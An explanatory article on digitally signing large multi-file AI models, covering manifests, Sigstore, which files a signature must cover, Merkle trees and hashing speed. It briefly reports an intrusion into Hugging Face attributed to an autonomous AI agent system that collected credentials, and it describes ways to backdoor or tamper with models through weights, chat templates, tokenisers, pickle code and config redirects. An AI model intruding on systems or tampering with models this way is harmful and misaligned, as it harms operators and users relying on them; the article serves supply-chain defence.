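# Signing very large, multi-file AI models: hashing, manifests and partial verification

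## What it takes to sign a model made of many files

Model signing uses digital signatures to let people who download an AI model check who released it and whether anyone has changed it since. Software publishers have long signed their programs for the same reason, but AI models are harder to sign, mainly because a released model is usually a very large folder of files. The weights (the numbers produced by training) are split across many big files. The folder also contains the small files needed to run the model: a configuration, a tokeniser that cuts text into the units the model works on, usually a prompt template, and sometimes code. A digital signature covers one short string of bytes, so someone has to decide which files to compute that string from and how to compute it. Those choices determine what anyone can check later.

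### A 140 GB example

Take a model of about 140 GB, with 30 weight files of roughly 4.7 GB each and a dozen small files, which an operator runs on eight machines. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct is almost exactly this. It has 70.6 billion parameters in a two-byte number format, according to Hugging Face's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-bigtensor*, which comes to 141 GB, and PaddleNLP's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct Files* lists 30 weight files and 12 others. NVIDIA's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct* (2025), an entry in the company's model catalogue, gives a size of 131.43 GB and carries the label "Signed". (The catalogue apparently counts a gigabyte as 2^30 bytes, which accounts for the difference.)

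The 12 small files total less than 20 MB, about one part in 7,000 of the whole, and most of that is the tokeniser. The configuration file, which holds settings such as the number of layers, is 873 bytes. Another of the 12 is a 58 KB index. The weights consist of named arrays of numbers called tensors, and each weight file holds many of them. The index maps every tensor's name to the file that contains it. Hugging Face's *Loading models* shows part of such an index for a smaller model in six files, where `model.embed_tokens.weight` is in the first file and `lm_head.weight` is in the last. A loading program reads the index to find out which files to open, so anyone who can rewrite the index can send the program to a different file for any tensor.

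The model does not depend on being split into 30 files. Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used library for running models, now splits weights only when they exceed 50 GB, so its default settings would probably put the same model into three files. One user has published a copy on the Hugging Face hub with the weights merged into a single file.

### Hash functions and digests

A hash function takes an input of any length and returns a short output of fixed length, called the digest. SHA-256, a very common choice, returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The same input always gives the same digest, and changing any one bit of the input gives a digest with no visible relation to the old one.

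The hub shows these digests for large files. Hugging Face's *Llama-3-70B / model-00001-of-00030.safetensors*, the page for one weight file of an older 70B model, lists a size of 4.58 GB and a SHA-256 digest that starts with 4f104f14 and ends with e0a7ad43. A second user uploaded a file with the same name to another repository, and its page, Hugging Face's *Llama-3-70b-Drop / model-00001-of-00030.safetensors*, lists the same 64-character digest. If the hub computed both digests correctly, a reader can conclude without downloading either file that the two are identical.

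That inference rests on collision resistance, meaning that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs x and y with H(x) = H(y). Such pairs must exist, because there are far more possible 4.58 GB files than 256-bit digests. But finding one by generic search takes on the order of 2^128 evaluations of an ideal 256-bit hash function, and nobody has published a collision for SHA-256. Replacing a file that already exists is even harder, taking on the order of 2^256 attempts, because the replacement must match one particular digest. Collision resistance is needed when the attacker prepares both files, for example by giving the signer a harmless file and keeping a harmful one with the same digest for later.

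A digest by itself detects accidental corruption, such as a broken download, but does little against an attacker who can also change the published digest. Someone who can swap a weight file on a hub can usually swap the digest shown there too.

### Signatures, and why the signer signs a digest

A digital signature ties the digest to a key that the attacker does not have. The signer generates a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which can go to everyone. The signer then computes σ = Sign(private key, d), where d is the digest, and publishes σ with the data. A verifier recomputes d from the data and runs Verify(public key, d, σ), which accepts or rejects the signature. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US federal standard, states that anyone can verify a signature but only the holder of the private key can create one. NIST's *Digital Signatures* states that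 a signature provides assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. The signer also cannot easily deny the signature later, a property that the standard calls non-repudiation.

There are two practical reasons to sign the digest instead of the data. The usual signature algorithms do arithmetic on numbers a few hundred or a few thousand bits long, so 140 GB of data must be hashed first. A company that keeps its private key on a separate, hardened device can also send that device 32 bytes instead of the whole model. However, a signature on H(m) is equally valid for any other data with the same digest, so the scheme needs a collision-resistant hash function.

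Almost all the time needed to sign a large model goes to hashing it. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, signed nine open models, the largest of them a 2.3 TB folder. Apart from hashing, signing took less than a second for every model, and most of that time was spent on a call to an online log. Verification took about 6 milliseconds on top of hashing.

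A model with 42 files has 42 digests, and the signer could sign each one separately. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project under the standards body OASIS, advises against this. Consumers would have to fetch and check many signatures, and the set could end up with files from different versions. An attacker could, for instance, combine last year's configuration with this year's weights, and every signature would still pass. CoSAI recommends one signed manifest, a list of all the files with their digests. OMS (OpenSSF Model Signing), the open specification for signing model folders, uses the same design. For the 140 GB model, the digests in such a list take up 42 × 32 = 1,344 bytes.

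### Who the signer is

Checking a signature against a public key shows that the holder of the matching private key made it, but not who that holder is. The usual solution is a certificate, a statement signed by a certificate authority that a given key belongs to a given name. This works, but the signer must keep the private key safe for years and, if someone steals it, persuade every user to stop trusting the key.

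Sigstore, an open-source project backed by the Open Source Security Foundation, removes the need for a long-lived signing key. The signer's program creates a new key pair, and the signer logs in to an account with a provider such as Google or Microsoft. The provider issues a token, which the program sends with the public key to Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio. Fulcio checks the token and returns a certificate that ties the key to the account, typically for only 10 minutes, as Meiklejohn and colleagues describe. The program signs the digest, deletes the private key, and submits the digest, signature and certificate to a public, append-only log called Rekor (Sigstore's *Overview* sets out the sequence). Rekor returns a timestamp and a proof that the entry is in the log. A verifier can then confirm that the signing took place while the certificate was valid, even years after it expired.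 Because the private key has been deleted, there is rarely a reason to revoke it. The identity can also be an automated job, such as a company's training pipeline. The log is public, so the owner of an identity can search it for signatures they never made, but Sigstore's *Security model* states that misbehaviour may go unnoticed if no third party watches the logs.

The verifier has to supply the signer's expected identity, which no log can provide. The verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the announcement of version 1.0 of the model-signing software, takes this identity and its provider as inputs. This check matters because attackers can sign models too. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite cases of namesquatting on Hugging Face, where people upload models under names resembling those of well-known organisations. Such a model could carry a valid signature from someone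 other than the organisation it appears to come from.

### The attacker

Model signing assumes an attacker who controls everything between the signer and the verifier, including the hub, the storage bucket and the network. This attacker can replace, add or delete any file, even the signature. The attacker does not have the signer's private key (or, with Sigstore, the signer's account) and does not control the verifier's machine or verification software.

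Attackers have come close to this position. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite 1,681 Hugging Face access tokens that researchers found leaked in 2023, each of which might have let an attacker upload files under someone else's name. They also note that a malicious insider at a hub could easily swap a model. In July 2026 an intruder used a malicious dataset to get into part of Hugging Face's production systems and collected cloud and cluster credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system of unknown origin, and OpenAI disclosed days later that its own models had played a part (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, but users of unsigned models mostly had to trust that finding because they had no publisher's signature to check their own copies against.

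A successful swap can do a lot of damage. Google's launch post for the signing library lists slight changes to the weights, hidden behaviours that only certain inputs trigger, and code that runs as soon as a program loads the file.

Against this attacker, a signature catches any change to a file that it covers. CoSAI writes that the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model is "completely eliminated", which seems right if the user checks the signature. But a hostile hub can still delete the signature in case the user accepts unsigned models, serve an old release with a genuine signature in place of a new one that fixed a flaw, or refuse to deliver anything. To stop the first two attacks, the user must reject unsigned models and know which version to expect. Users often do not check signatures at all. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that, as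 of July 2026, producers such as NVIDIA sign their models, but enforcement on the serving side remains manual.

Signing a model does not prevent some other attacks. According to Sigstore's *Threat Model*, someone who takes over a signer's account can sign anything that users trust that account to sign, and someone who takes over Fulcio can obtain certificates in any name. The public log helps people notice these attacks but does not stop them. A signature also cannot reveal tampering that happened before signing. Google's guarantee explicitly assumes that the training infrastructure is uncompromised, and CoSAI advises producers to sign as soon as training ends, since an insider could otherwise change the model between training and publication.

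### What no signature proves

A valid signature establishes that a particular identity signed these particular bytes. According to Sigstore's documentation, it does not establish that the person who logged in was entitled to the account, that the signer should have signed this artifact, or that the artifact is "good". CoSAI adds that signing does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. If a publisher trains a hidden backdoor into the 140 GB model and then signs all 42 files, the model will pass every signature check, because the files have not changed since they were signed. Similarly, a third party who signs a quantised file (a version of the model at lower numerical precision) proves who made it, but *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) stresses that this leaves open whether the file is faithful to the original.

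Publishers can also sign statements about a model, called attestations, such as what data it was trained on or how it scored on a test. The signature doesn't prove that these statements are true. CoSAI ends every such claim with "as attested by identity A" and leaves the consumer to decide whether to believe A. The signature does make the publisher accountable, because everyone can see who claimed a score that turns out to be false.

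### Where the difficulties lie

The developers of the model-signing software started from the observation that existing tools did not suit models. *ML Model Signing* (Maruseac, 2024), a talk given in October by a Google security engineer, attributes this largely to a model being many disparate files in one directory, often several hundred gigabytes in total, in formats that hardly exist outside machine learning.

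- Hashing 140 GB as one continuous stream is slow, because SHA-256 must process the bytes in order and cannot spread a single stream over many processor cores.
- A server that first checks the model and then loads it may have to read every byte from disk twice.
- One folder can hold several kinds of file, and sometimes the same weights in more than one format, so a signing tool needs rules that do not depend on any of them.
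- Each of the eight machines may need only about an eighth of the weights, some 17.5 GB, but the digest of a whole file is of no use to a machine that reads part of it.
- Any later change to the files breaks the match with the signature, even a merger of the 30 weight files into one that leaves every weight as it was.

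## Deciding which files the signature must cover

The safest rule is to sign every file in the folder. Publishers may want to leave some out because they correct the documentation after release, download tools add their own files, and many people regard only the weights as the model. A file can safely be left out only if an attacker would gain nothing by changing it, which depends on the kind of file.

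### What an attacker gains from each kind of file

The signature should cover the weights, because an attacker can plant a hidden behaviour by retraining them slightly, and nobody can spot the change by reading 70 billion numbers. It should also cover several of the small files, because an attacker can get a similar result by changing one of them, with less skill and hardware than retraining takes.

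The weight index of the 140 GB model maps 723 tensor names to 30 weight files. An attacker who changes only the index can do limited damage, because each name occurs in just one file. A program that follows a false entry won't find the tensor there, and will either stop or fill the gap with random numbers and print a warning. An attacker who can also add a file can do much more damage, because a new index entry can then replace any tensor with one the attacker chose.

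A wrong value in the configuration file can degrade the model's answers without causing an error. In the Llama 3 family, the `rope_theta` setting, which controls how the model represents the distance between words, is 500,000. If someone changed it to 10,000, the model would still load and all 30 weight files would still match their digests, but the answers would get worse. The configuration can also name code or other repositories for the loader to fetch, which gives an attacker more direct control.

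The tokeniser assigns a number to each of about 128,000 pieces of text, and the model works only with the numbers. Suppose an attacker swaps the numbers for "yes" and "no". The model calculates exactly as before, but when it produces the original number for "yes", the user reads "no".

A chat model receives one long text, which a small program called the prompt template (or chat template) builds from the operator's instructions and the user's messages. An attacker can add a sentence to the template, such as an instruction to recommend a certain product, and the model will receive it in every conversation. Templates can contain conditions, so the attacker could instead make the sentence appear only when the user mentions a particular subject. Neither the user nor the operator normally looks at the finished text.

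Some models need code that the standard libraries lack, so their publishers put Python files in the model folder. An attacker who changes one of these files can run any program with the rights of the user who loads the model, which may include access to customer data or cloud credentials. Transformers runs such files only if the user turns on `trust_remote_code`, but a model with its own code often can't be loaded any other way. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) reports four malicious models published by attackers. One contained a reverse shell, which connects the victim's machine to the attacker's and accepts commands from it. Hugging Face removed that model within two days.

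An adapter is a small set of additional weights, often a few hundred megabytes or less for a model of this size, that changes the model's behaviour when the loader combines it with the original weights. Publishers use adapters to ship fine-tuned models without shipping the full weights again. An attacker can use a hostile adapter to much the same effect as changing the original weights, with far less to train and upload.

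Documentation does not affect a model's computation, but people copy commands from it. *A Rusty Link in the AI Supply Chain* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2025) assumes in its threat model that most users will run the code in a README file without suspecting the configuration file it loads. An attacker could also change the README to tell users to install a malicious package or skip the signature check.

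### Weight formats and what one digest hides

Publishers store weights in several formats, and the format determines how much an attacker can do with a weight file. It also determines how much a verifier can learn from a digest mismatch, since a digest covers the whole file and doesn't show which part changed.

Pickle is Python's built-in method for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects, which can include calling a function that the file names. PyTorch's older weight files, which usually end in `.bin` or `.pt`, are archives that hold a pickle along with the raw numbers, so loading one can run an attacker's code. Since version 2.6, PyTorch's loader has by default allowed only a short list of functions, but users can turn this protection off.

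Pickle remains widespread. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched open-source projects for 16,977 Hugging Face models that a public database lists as unsafe, because of pickle or for other reasons. They found 3,757 of the models (22.1%) in at least one project. One sentiment classifier, which the database flags for code execution through pickle, had more than 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 repositories. A flagged model is not necessarily malicious, however, and confirmed attacks are much rarer. Ding and colleagues cite an earlier scan of more than 705,000 models that found 91 malicious ones.

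A signature on a pickle file identifies who vouches for the code inside, which helps only if the user trusts that signer to run code on their machine. The user must also check the signature before loading the file, since the code runs during loading. CoSAI mentions a stricter company policy of refusing pickle files even when the signature is valid. If a pickle file's digest does not match, the user cannot tell from the mismatch whether someone altered a weight or added a program.

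Safetensors, the format of the 30 weight files in the example, has no instructions for calling functions. The first eight bytes of a file give the length of a header. The header is a piece of structured text that lists every tensor's name, number type, shape and position, and after it come the raw numbers. An entry looks like this:

`"model.layers.0.self_attn.q_proj.weight": {"dtype": "BF16", "shape": [8192, 8192], "data_offsets": [0, 134217728]}`

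The tensor has 8,192 × 8,192 two-byte numbers, or 134,217,728 bytes. The offsets are measured from the end of the header.

An attacker can do harm by changing the header alone. In each layer of this model, the key and value tensors (two arrays the model uses to relate words to one another) have the same shape. If someone swapped their names in the header, the file would load normally with every number intact, but the layer would compute nonsense. Other header changes, such as an extra space or a new line in the optional comments field, do not affect what the model computes. Any of these changes would completely change the digest of the 4.7 GB file.

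GGUF, the format used by llama.cpp, packs almost everything into a single file. The file begins with the format version and some counts, followed by a list of settings that includes the model's configuration, the tokeniser's vocabulary and usually the prompt template. Next come the names, shapes and positions of the tensors, and then the weights themselves. At roughly four bits per weight, the 140 GB model becomes a GGUF file of about 40 GB. Because one digest covers both the weights and the template, a publisher cannot sign the weights and forget the template. But a publisher who corrects one word of the template has to hash all 40 GB again and issue a new signature, and comparing the old and new digests does not show users that the weights are the same.

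### The evidence on partial signing

In partial signing, the signature covers only some of the files that the model uses, typically the weights. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, studied what an attacker can do with the other files. They left the weights alone and changed a wrapper (the code that builds the prompt and formats the answer) and a settings file that the wrapper reads. Together, these two files altered the model's answer after the model had produced it. The alteration was harmless, and in most tests it was a visible banner at the start of the answer. The researchers tested this with seven sets of questions in fifteen deployments, eleven with open models on their own machines and four with commercial models over the network.

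The altered output appeared in 90 to 100% of cases without any defence, depending on the model, and in 73 to 82% with partial signing.

A signature on the weights cannot suppress a banner that other code adds, so the drop is not a benefit of signing. The paper's overview of defences lists partial signing as failing to block the attack, and the paper attributes success rates below 100% to differences in how the answers were displayed, parsed and filtered. The exact percentages also deserve little weight. For fourteen of the fifteen models, the success rate under partial signing is exactly 2 percentage points above the rate under a quite different defence, a scanner that inspects the settings file, and for the remaining model the gap is 3 points. Separate measurements would rarely differ by such a constant amount, and the paper does not explain the pattern.

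Changing a file that a signature does not cover cannot invalidate the signature. Testing on fifteen models adds little support for this conclusion, because the changed code runs after the model has finished and works in much the same way for any model.

The study is more informative about how easily such a change could escape notice. Accuracy fell from 13.7% to 13.4% on a set of school mathematics problems and rose from 84.3% to 86.0% on a news classification task. The scores were partly bound to stay stable because the scoring program removed the banner before reading the answers. The added delay averaged less than 0.5%. Hugging Face gave no security warning when the researchers uploaded a demonstration application with the altered files.

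Arif and colleagues call partial signing a common practice but give no count. The main tool, the model-signing library, covers the whole model folder by default, except for a few files that belong to Git, the version-control system. However, a wrapper is often part of an application and sits outside that folder. A signature over the 42 files of the 140 GB model would not cover a chat website that the operator has built around it, so the operator would need to sign or otherwise protect that code separately.

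### Why signing everything is not enough

Signing the complete bundle and verifying it when the model runs would detect any change made to the files after the publisher signed them. Arif and colleagues say this would prevent their attack "by construction", but the attacker in their scenario is a malicious developer who adds an altered wrapper to a sound model and re-uploads the result, which users take for an official release. This developer can also sign the new bundle, producing a valid signature that covers every file.

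The claim therefore holds only if the verifier requires the original publisher's identity. IBM's *Signature verification* gives a command for checking the company's Granite models that specifies the account Granite.Preview@ibm.com and IBM's own login service, so it would reject a re-uploader's bundle. The user has to get the expected identity from a source that the attacker does not control, which rules out a README in the same download because a re-uploader can write their own address there.

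Signatures that a hub makes automatically are weaker in this respect. Sigstore proposed that hubs could sign unsigned models at upload. OpenSSF, the foundation behind OMS, describes a similar plan in which the hub displays a "signed" status and access controls limit who can sign for an organisation. If the controls work, a stranger cannot sign as Meta, but a namesquatter could still get a genuine "signed" status under a similar name.

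Checking the identity also fails when the attacker is the publisher. Arif and colleagues expect developers to pick up hostile wrappers by copying example applications and notebooks, in which case whoever wrote the example is the publisher the developer expects. They acknowledge a similar limit in their proposed defence, which compares the running wrapper with a trusted copy and cannot detect that the trusted copy is malicious. Developers who adapt someone else's wrapper will break its signature anyway, so they have to read the code and sign their own version.

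### Rejecting files that the manifest does not list

A verifier could hash each file listed in the signed manifest and compare the result with the digest recorded there. This detects altered and missing files, but not added ones. Let M be the set of (path, digest) pairs in the manifest, and F the set of pairs the verifier computes from all the files in the folder. The method above accepts the folder whenever F contains M. A strict verifier accepts it only if F = M, so it also rejects folders with added files.

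Additional files matter because loading programs look for files with certain names. Transformers checks for a single weight file called `model.safetensors` before it looks for a weight index. If an attacker adds a file with that name, Transformers will load it instead of the 30 signed weight files, which will all still match their digests. If the companion library for adapters is installed, adding a file called `adapter_config.json` can similarly make Transformers treat the folder as an adapter and load whatever base model is specified in that file.

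Sigstore's *model_signing* overview describes the strict method, in which the library hashes the folder to build a new manifest and treats any difference from the signed one as a failure. However, the hashing function also accepts an explicit list of files, and an application that passes it only the files named in the manifest loses the protection against extra files. CoSAI suggests that hubs, too, could reject uploads with components that the manifest does not list.

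A strict check produces false alarms. A Mac may add a `.DS_Store` file to any folder someone opens, and Hugging Face's download tool can leave a `.cache` folder beside the model. IBM tells users to confirm, before they run the check, that no files have been added, removed or modified. It also tells them to fetch the weights with git-lfs, a Git extension for large files, because a plain Git checkout contains short text files in place of the weights and would fail the check.

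Requiring the folder to match the manifest exactly is also inconvenient when a hub offers the same weights in two formats. CoSAI notes that per-file digests let users check only the files they need, for instance the safetensors version without the pickle version. The verifier can then accept a folder if every file in it is in the manifest and it contains every file on a separate list of required files. The operator should write that list, since otherwise an attacker could delete a file such as the generation settings, and the loader would use its defaults without an error.

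An operator can avoid most of these problems by copying the listed files into an empty folder, checking them there and loading the model from that folder. The loader then never reads files that the download tool or an attacker added to the original folder.

### Ignore lists, links and hidden folders

Every exception to the closed set gives an attacker a place to put files. According to the documentation for Sigstore's hashing functions, *model_signing.hashing*, the library ignores four Git and GitHub paths by default: `.git/`, `.gitattributes`, `.github/` and `.gitignore`. Users can add more, and if they add a folder, the library also ignores everything inside it. The documentation describes ignored paths as files that do not affect the model's behaviour or that the publisher will not distribute.

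Whether a file affects the model's behaviour depends on the program that loads it. For example, Python keeps compiled copies of code files in folders called `__pycache__`, and it may run a compiled copy instead of the source. Someone who ignored these folders to avoid false alarms could run unsigned code even though the source file is correctly signed. A safer rule is to ignore only files that no program will read when it loads or runs the model, and to delete those files before deployment.

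The signer and the verifier need to ignore the same paths, or an untouched model will fail the check. OMS records the ignored paths in the signed data, so an attacker cannot extend the list. But the signer may have ignored too many files, and a verifier who adopts the list without reviewing it will leave the same files unchecked. Sigstore's example ignores `README.md`.

Hidden folders, whose names start with a dot, are easy to overlook because most file browsers do not show them. The library hashes them like any others, apart from the Git paths. Ignoring `.git/` is reasonable for loading a model, since loaders have no reason to read it, but this folder can contain scripts that Git runs automatically. If an operator received the model as an archive or from a storage bucket, with `.git/` included, running Git commands in the model's folder could execute an attacker's script even though the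 model passed verification.

A symbolic link is an entry in a folder that points to a file somewhere else. When a program hashes the link, it normally reads the target, which may lie outside the model folder and belong to someone else. The digest is correct when it is checked, but anyone who can write to the target can later change the model without touching the folder. The signing library stops with an error when it finds a symbolic link, unless the user allows links. This default is sensible, but it causes trouble with Hugging Face's download tool, which normally keeps files in a shared cache and fills the model folder with links to them. The operator can either allow links and protect the cache as carefully as the model, or make a copy with ordinary files. Copying 140 GB takes time and disk space, but the operator then doesn't have to protect the cache as well.

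### Code and models from other repositories

The library never reads files outside the model folder. If a signed file refers to another repository, the signature covers the reference but not what it points to. The configuration of a model with custom code can name a Python class in somebody else's repository, and Transformers will download and run that class if the user has enabled `trust_remote_code`. An adapter's configuration names its base model in the same way. In both cases, the owner of the other repository can change its contents at any time, and every signature on the original folder will still verify.

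Ding and colleagues searched the configuration files of 150,000 Hugging Face repositories for suspicious entries. They used simple rules to find file paths, web addresses, and any `_name_or_path` key whose value differed from the repository's own name. They consider this key a risk because an attacker could use it to send users to a malicious model. The rules flagged 13,091 repositories for file paths, 1,324 for web addresses and 35,761 for references to other repositories.

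Nearly all of these were probably harmless. The researchers checked 1,000 of the flagged repositories with a tool based on language models and then by hand, and only two remained suspicious. Transformers often writes the name of the starting model into `_name_or_path`, so an ordinary fine-tuned model would trigger the rule. If the sample was random, about 100 of the roughly 50,000 flags would be justified, though an estimate based on two cases has a wide margin of error. Even those two are uncertain, since both configurations referred to unknown repositories, which the researchers describe only as a potential risk to users, and one belonged to an account called HuggingWorm, which may be a security demonstration.

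The study therefore shows that configuration files can redirect a loader, but it gives little evidence that attackers often do this. Signing would not have exposed the two suspicious cases, because the account holders had apparently uploaded the files that way themselves. Signing protects against references inserted later, but to guard against those the publisher included, a user has to read the configuration or stop the loader from following them.

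Publishers can avoid the problem by copying the external code into the folder and signing it with the rest. If they want to keep the reference, they can give the exact version, which Git identifies by a digest. This protects users against later edits, but it protects against a hostile hub only if the download program checks the files against the digest. Operators can also disconnect the loader from the network. A model that needs something from outside will then fail to load, revealing the reference before the model goes into service.

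Few developers seem to take such precautions. Nguyen and colleagues analysed recurring patterns in code that uses flagged models, drawn from 1,156 Python files in 817 repositories, and found no pattern that included a check of the model's origin. Developers who load flagged models are probably less careful than average, so the result may not hold for other developers.

### An inclusion list for the 140 GB model

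In the running example, the publisher has added two Python files to the usual small files and ships no adapter. The table shows which files the signature should cover.

| Files | Number | Signed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| `model-00001-of-00030.safetensors` and the other weight files | 30 | Yes | They determine the model's behaviour. |
| `model.safetensors.index.json` | 1 | Yes | The loader uses it to choose which weight files to open. |
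| `config.json`, `generation_config.json` | 2 | Yes | They hold the model's settings and can refer to outside code. |
| `tokenizer.json`, `tokenizer_config.json`, `special_tokens_map.json` | 3 | Yes | They determine which text each number stands for. |
| `chat_template.jinja` | 1 | Yes | It can add hidden instructions to every prompt. |
| `configuration_example.py`, `modeling_example.py` | 2 | Yes | They run with the user's rights. |
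| `README.md`, `LICENSE`, `USE_POLICY.md` | 3 | Yes | Users act on them. |
| `model.sig` | 1 | No | A signature file cannot contain its own digest. |
| Attestation files | Any | No | Publishers may add them later, and each has its own signature. |
| `.git/`, `.gitattributes`, `.github/`, `.gitignore` | Any | No | The loader does not read them, and the operator should delete them. |

The manifest has 42 entries. Any other file should cause the check to fail, including an adapter or a second copy of the weights.

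The README is the only difficult choice. Publishers edit it more often than any other file, and each edit breaks a signature that covers it. But the README may also record which model this one was derived from. Nguyen and colleagues used base-model tags that record this, which on Hugging Face normally come from the README, to identify 419 models that others had fine-tuned from flagged ones. A publisher who expects frequent corrections can put the changeable text on a website and keep a short, stable README in the folder, or sign again after each edit. If they have stored the other 41 digests safely, they need to hash only the README, which takes a fraction of a second.

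## Hashing hundreds of gigabytes

The publisher of the 140 GB model now has 42 files to hash. The dozen small files take a fraction of a second, so nearly all the time goes to the 30 weight files. The publisher hashes the files once per release, but users must hash them again to check the signature, and an operator with eight machines may do so whenever a machine restarts. If the check delays each restart by two minutes, operators will be tempted to skip it.

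### Why one stream keeps only one core busy

SHA-256 pads its input to a multiple of 64 bytes and cuts it into 64-byte blocks, M₁ to Mₙ. It works through the blocks in order and keeps a 256-bit state, which starts from a fixed value H₀. A compression function f combines the current state with the next block and returns a new state:

Hᵢ = f(Hᵢ₋₁, Mᵢ)

The state after the last block is the digest. Cryptographers call this the Merkle–Damgård construction.

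The 140 GB of weights make about 2.2 billion blocks. A second processor core cannot start halfway through because it needs the state from the first half, which in practice can only be obtained by processing that half. A machine with 64 cores therefore hashes a single stream no faster than one with a single core of the same kind. Many processors have SHA-256 instructions that make each step faster, but each step still depends on the one before.

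### Cutting the input into pieces

To use more cores, the signer has to cut the data into pieces, hash each piece separately and combine the digests. The simplest way is to cut between files, so that each of the 30 weight files gets its own SHA-256 digest and different cores work on different files. This method produces the ordinary file digests that hubs display, but its speed depends on how the publisher split the weights. If someone merges the 30 files into one, a single core has to hash all the weights.

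Fixed chunks avoid that dependence. The signer cuts every file at regular intervals, such as every gigabyte, and hashes each chunk as if it were a separate file. A merged 140 GB file then gives 140 chunks, enough to keep all the cores of any normal server busy. The signer and the verifier have to use the same chunk size, because different cuts give different digests. They also cannot compare the chunk digests with a SHA-256 digest of the whole file. If the publisher signed only the whole-file digest, the user has to compute it in one stream, however many cores are free.

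The digests of 140 chunks take up 4,480 bytes, and the signer can sign the list directly. Smaller chunks make the list unwieldy. Splitting the model into 8,192-byte chunks produces about 17 million digests, which take up 547 MB. A Merkle tree reduces any number of digests to a single root digest.

### A Merkle tree on four chunks

Suppose the signer cuts one 4.7 GB weight file into four chunks of about 1.2 GB, called c₁ to c₄. Below, H is SHA-256, ‖ joins two byte strings, and 00 and 01 are single-byte prefixes.

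1. The signer hashes each chunk with the prefix 00, which gives four leaves: L₁ = H(00 ‖ c₁), L₂ = H(00 ‖ c₂), L₃ = H(00 ‖ c₃) and L₄ = H(00 ‖ c₄). Four cores can do this at the same time.
2. The signer joins the leaves in pairs and hashes each pair with the prefix 01, which gives two parents: P₁ = H(01 ‖ L₁ ‖ L₂) and P₂ = H(01 ‖ L₃ ‖ L₄).
3. The signer joins the two parents and hashes them in the same way: R = H(01 ‖ P₁ ‖ P₂). R is the root digest.

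If an attacker changes one bit of c₃, then L₃, P₂ and R also change, unless the attacker finds a collision at one of these steps. A signer who changes c₃ on purpose needs to recompute only L₃, P₂ and R, because L₄ and P₁ are still valid. In a tree over 17 million chunks, the path from a chunk to the root has about 24 parents. The same structure lets a machine check a single chunk with an inclusion proof, which a later section explains.

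Each parent hash takes only 65 bytes as input, while each leaf hash takes a whole chunk, so even with chunks of 8,192 bytes the parents account for less than 2% of the hashing.

The prefixes prevent an attacker from passing off parents as chunks. Without them, P₁ would be H(L₁ ‖ L₂), which is also the leaf of a chunk whose content is L₁ ‖ L₂. An attacker could then make a 128-byte file from two chunks, L₁ ‖ L₂ and L₃ ‖ L₄, with the same root as the original 4.7 GB file. The signature would be valid for data that nobody signed. The scheme would no longer be collision resistant, and any program that relied on the root to identify one file could go wrong, although the attacker cannot choose the 128 bytes freely and they would hardly make a working model. With the prefixes, a leaf and a parent can have the same digest only if SHA-256 itself has a collision. Certificate Transparency, the system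 of public logs for website certificates, uses the same two prefixes.

Trees with an odd number of nodes on some level need a similar precaution. Some designs copy the last digest to complete the pair, so the chunks c₁, c₂, c₃ have the same root as c₁, c₂, c₃, c₃. Bitcoin's software had this flaw until developers discovered it in 2012. The signer can avoid the problem by moving the unpaired digest up a level unchanged, or by signing the total length along with the root.

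BLAKE3, a hash function published in 2020, has a built-in tree. It cuts the input into chunks of 1,024 bytes, hashes each in 64-byte blocks and joins the results in pairs. Flags inside its compression function distinguish chunks, parents and the root, so users don't need to add prefixes. Because the chunk size is fixed, everyone who applies BLAKE3 to the same file gets the same 256-bit digest, however many cores they use. Even on one core, BLAKE3 is usually faster than SHA-256, because vector instructions (which apply one operation to several numbers at once) let the core process several chunks in parallel. Its main drawback is that NIST has not approved it, which matters to organisations that must follow US federal standards.

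### How long 140 GB takes

An early README for Sigstore's model-signing software includes a benchmark comparing two ways to hash a folder: as a tree of files and as a list of 1 GB chunks. Only the list version spread its work across CPU cores. The benchmark is undated and consists of a single run, so it is useful mainly as history and for rough estimates.

On a machine with 48 virtual processors, signing the 14 GB model falcon-7b took 12.2 seconds with the folder tree and 2.1 seconds with the list. For a 2.8 GB model, the times were 4.6 and 1.9 seconds. Signing an 8 KB model took about a second with either method, which is roughly the fixed overhead. Subtracting that overhead leaves about 11.4 seconds for hashing 14 GB in sequence, or roughly 1.25 GB/s for one core. At that rate a 1 GB chunk takes 0.8 seconds, so if all the chunks are hashed at once, signing should take just under 2 seconds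 in total, close to the measured 2.1.

On a second machine, with two virtual processors and 4 GB of memory, both methods took about two minutes for falcon-7b. The two virtual processors may have shared one physical core, as is common in the cloud, or the disk may have limited the speed. The larger machine had 200 GB of memory and may still have held the freshly downloaded model there, so its times may not include reading from disk. The small machine's results are also erratic. With the list method, it signed the 2.8 GB model in 13.8 seconds but took 25.9 seconds to verify it.

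More recent figures for SHA-256 are estimates. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) estimates that a CPU would take about 50 to 100 hours to hash 10,000 models of 50 GB each in sequence, which is 1.4 to 2.8 GB/s. But it also says that hashing a single 100 GB model can take several minutes, which implies a much lower rate. So 1.25 GB/s per core is plausible, though probably somewhat low for a recent server.

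The time for a whole model is approximately

T = max(S / (w × r), L / r, S / D)

where S is the total size, w the number of cores, r the rate of one core, L the size of the largest piece that one core has to hash alone, and D the speed at which the storage delivers data. The formula assumes that the program reads and hashes at the same time. The table uses 16 cores at 1.25 GB/s. It compares a fast local drive, which delivers about 7 GB/s, with network storage at 1 GB/s.

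| Layout and method | Hashing alone | From the local drive | From network storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 files, one after another | 112 s | 112 s | 140 s |
| 30 files in parallel | 7 s | 20 s | 140 s |
| 3 files of up to 50 GB, in parallel | 40 s | 40 s | 140 s |
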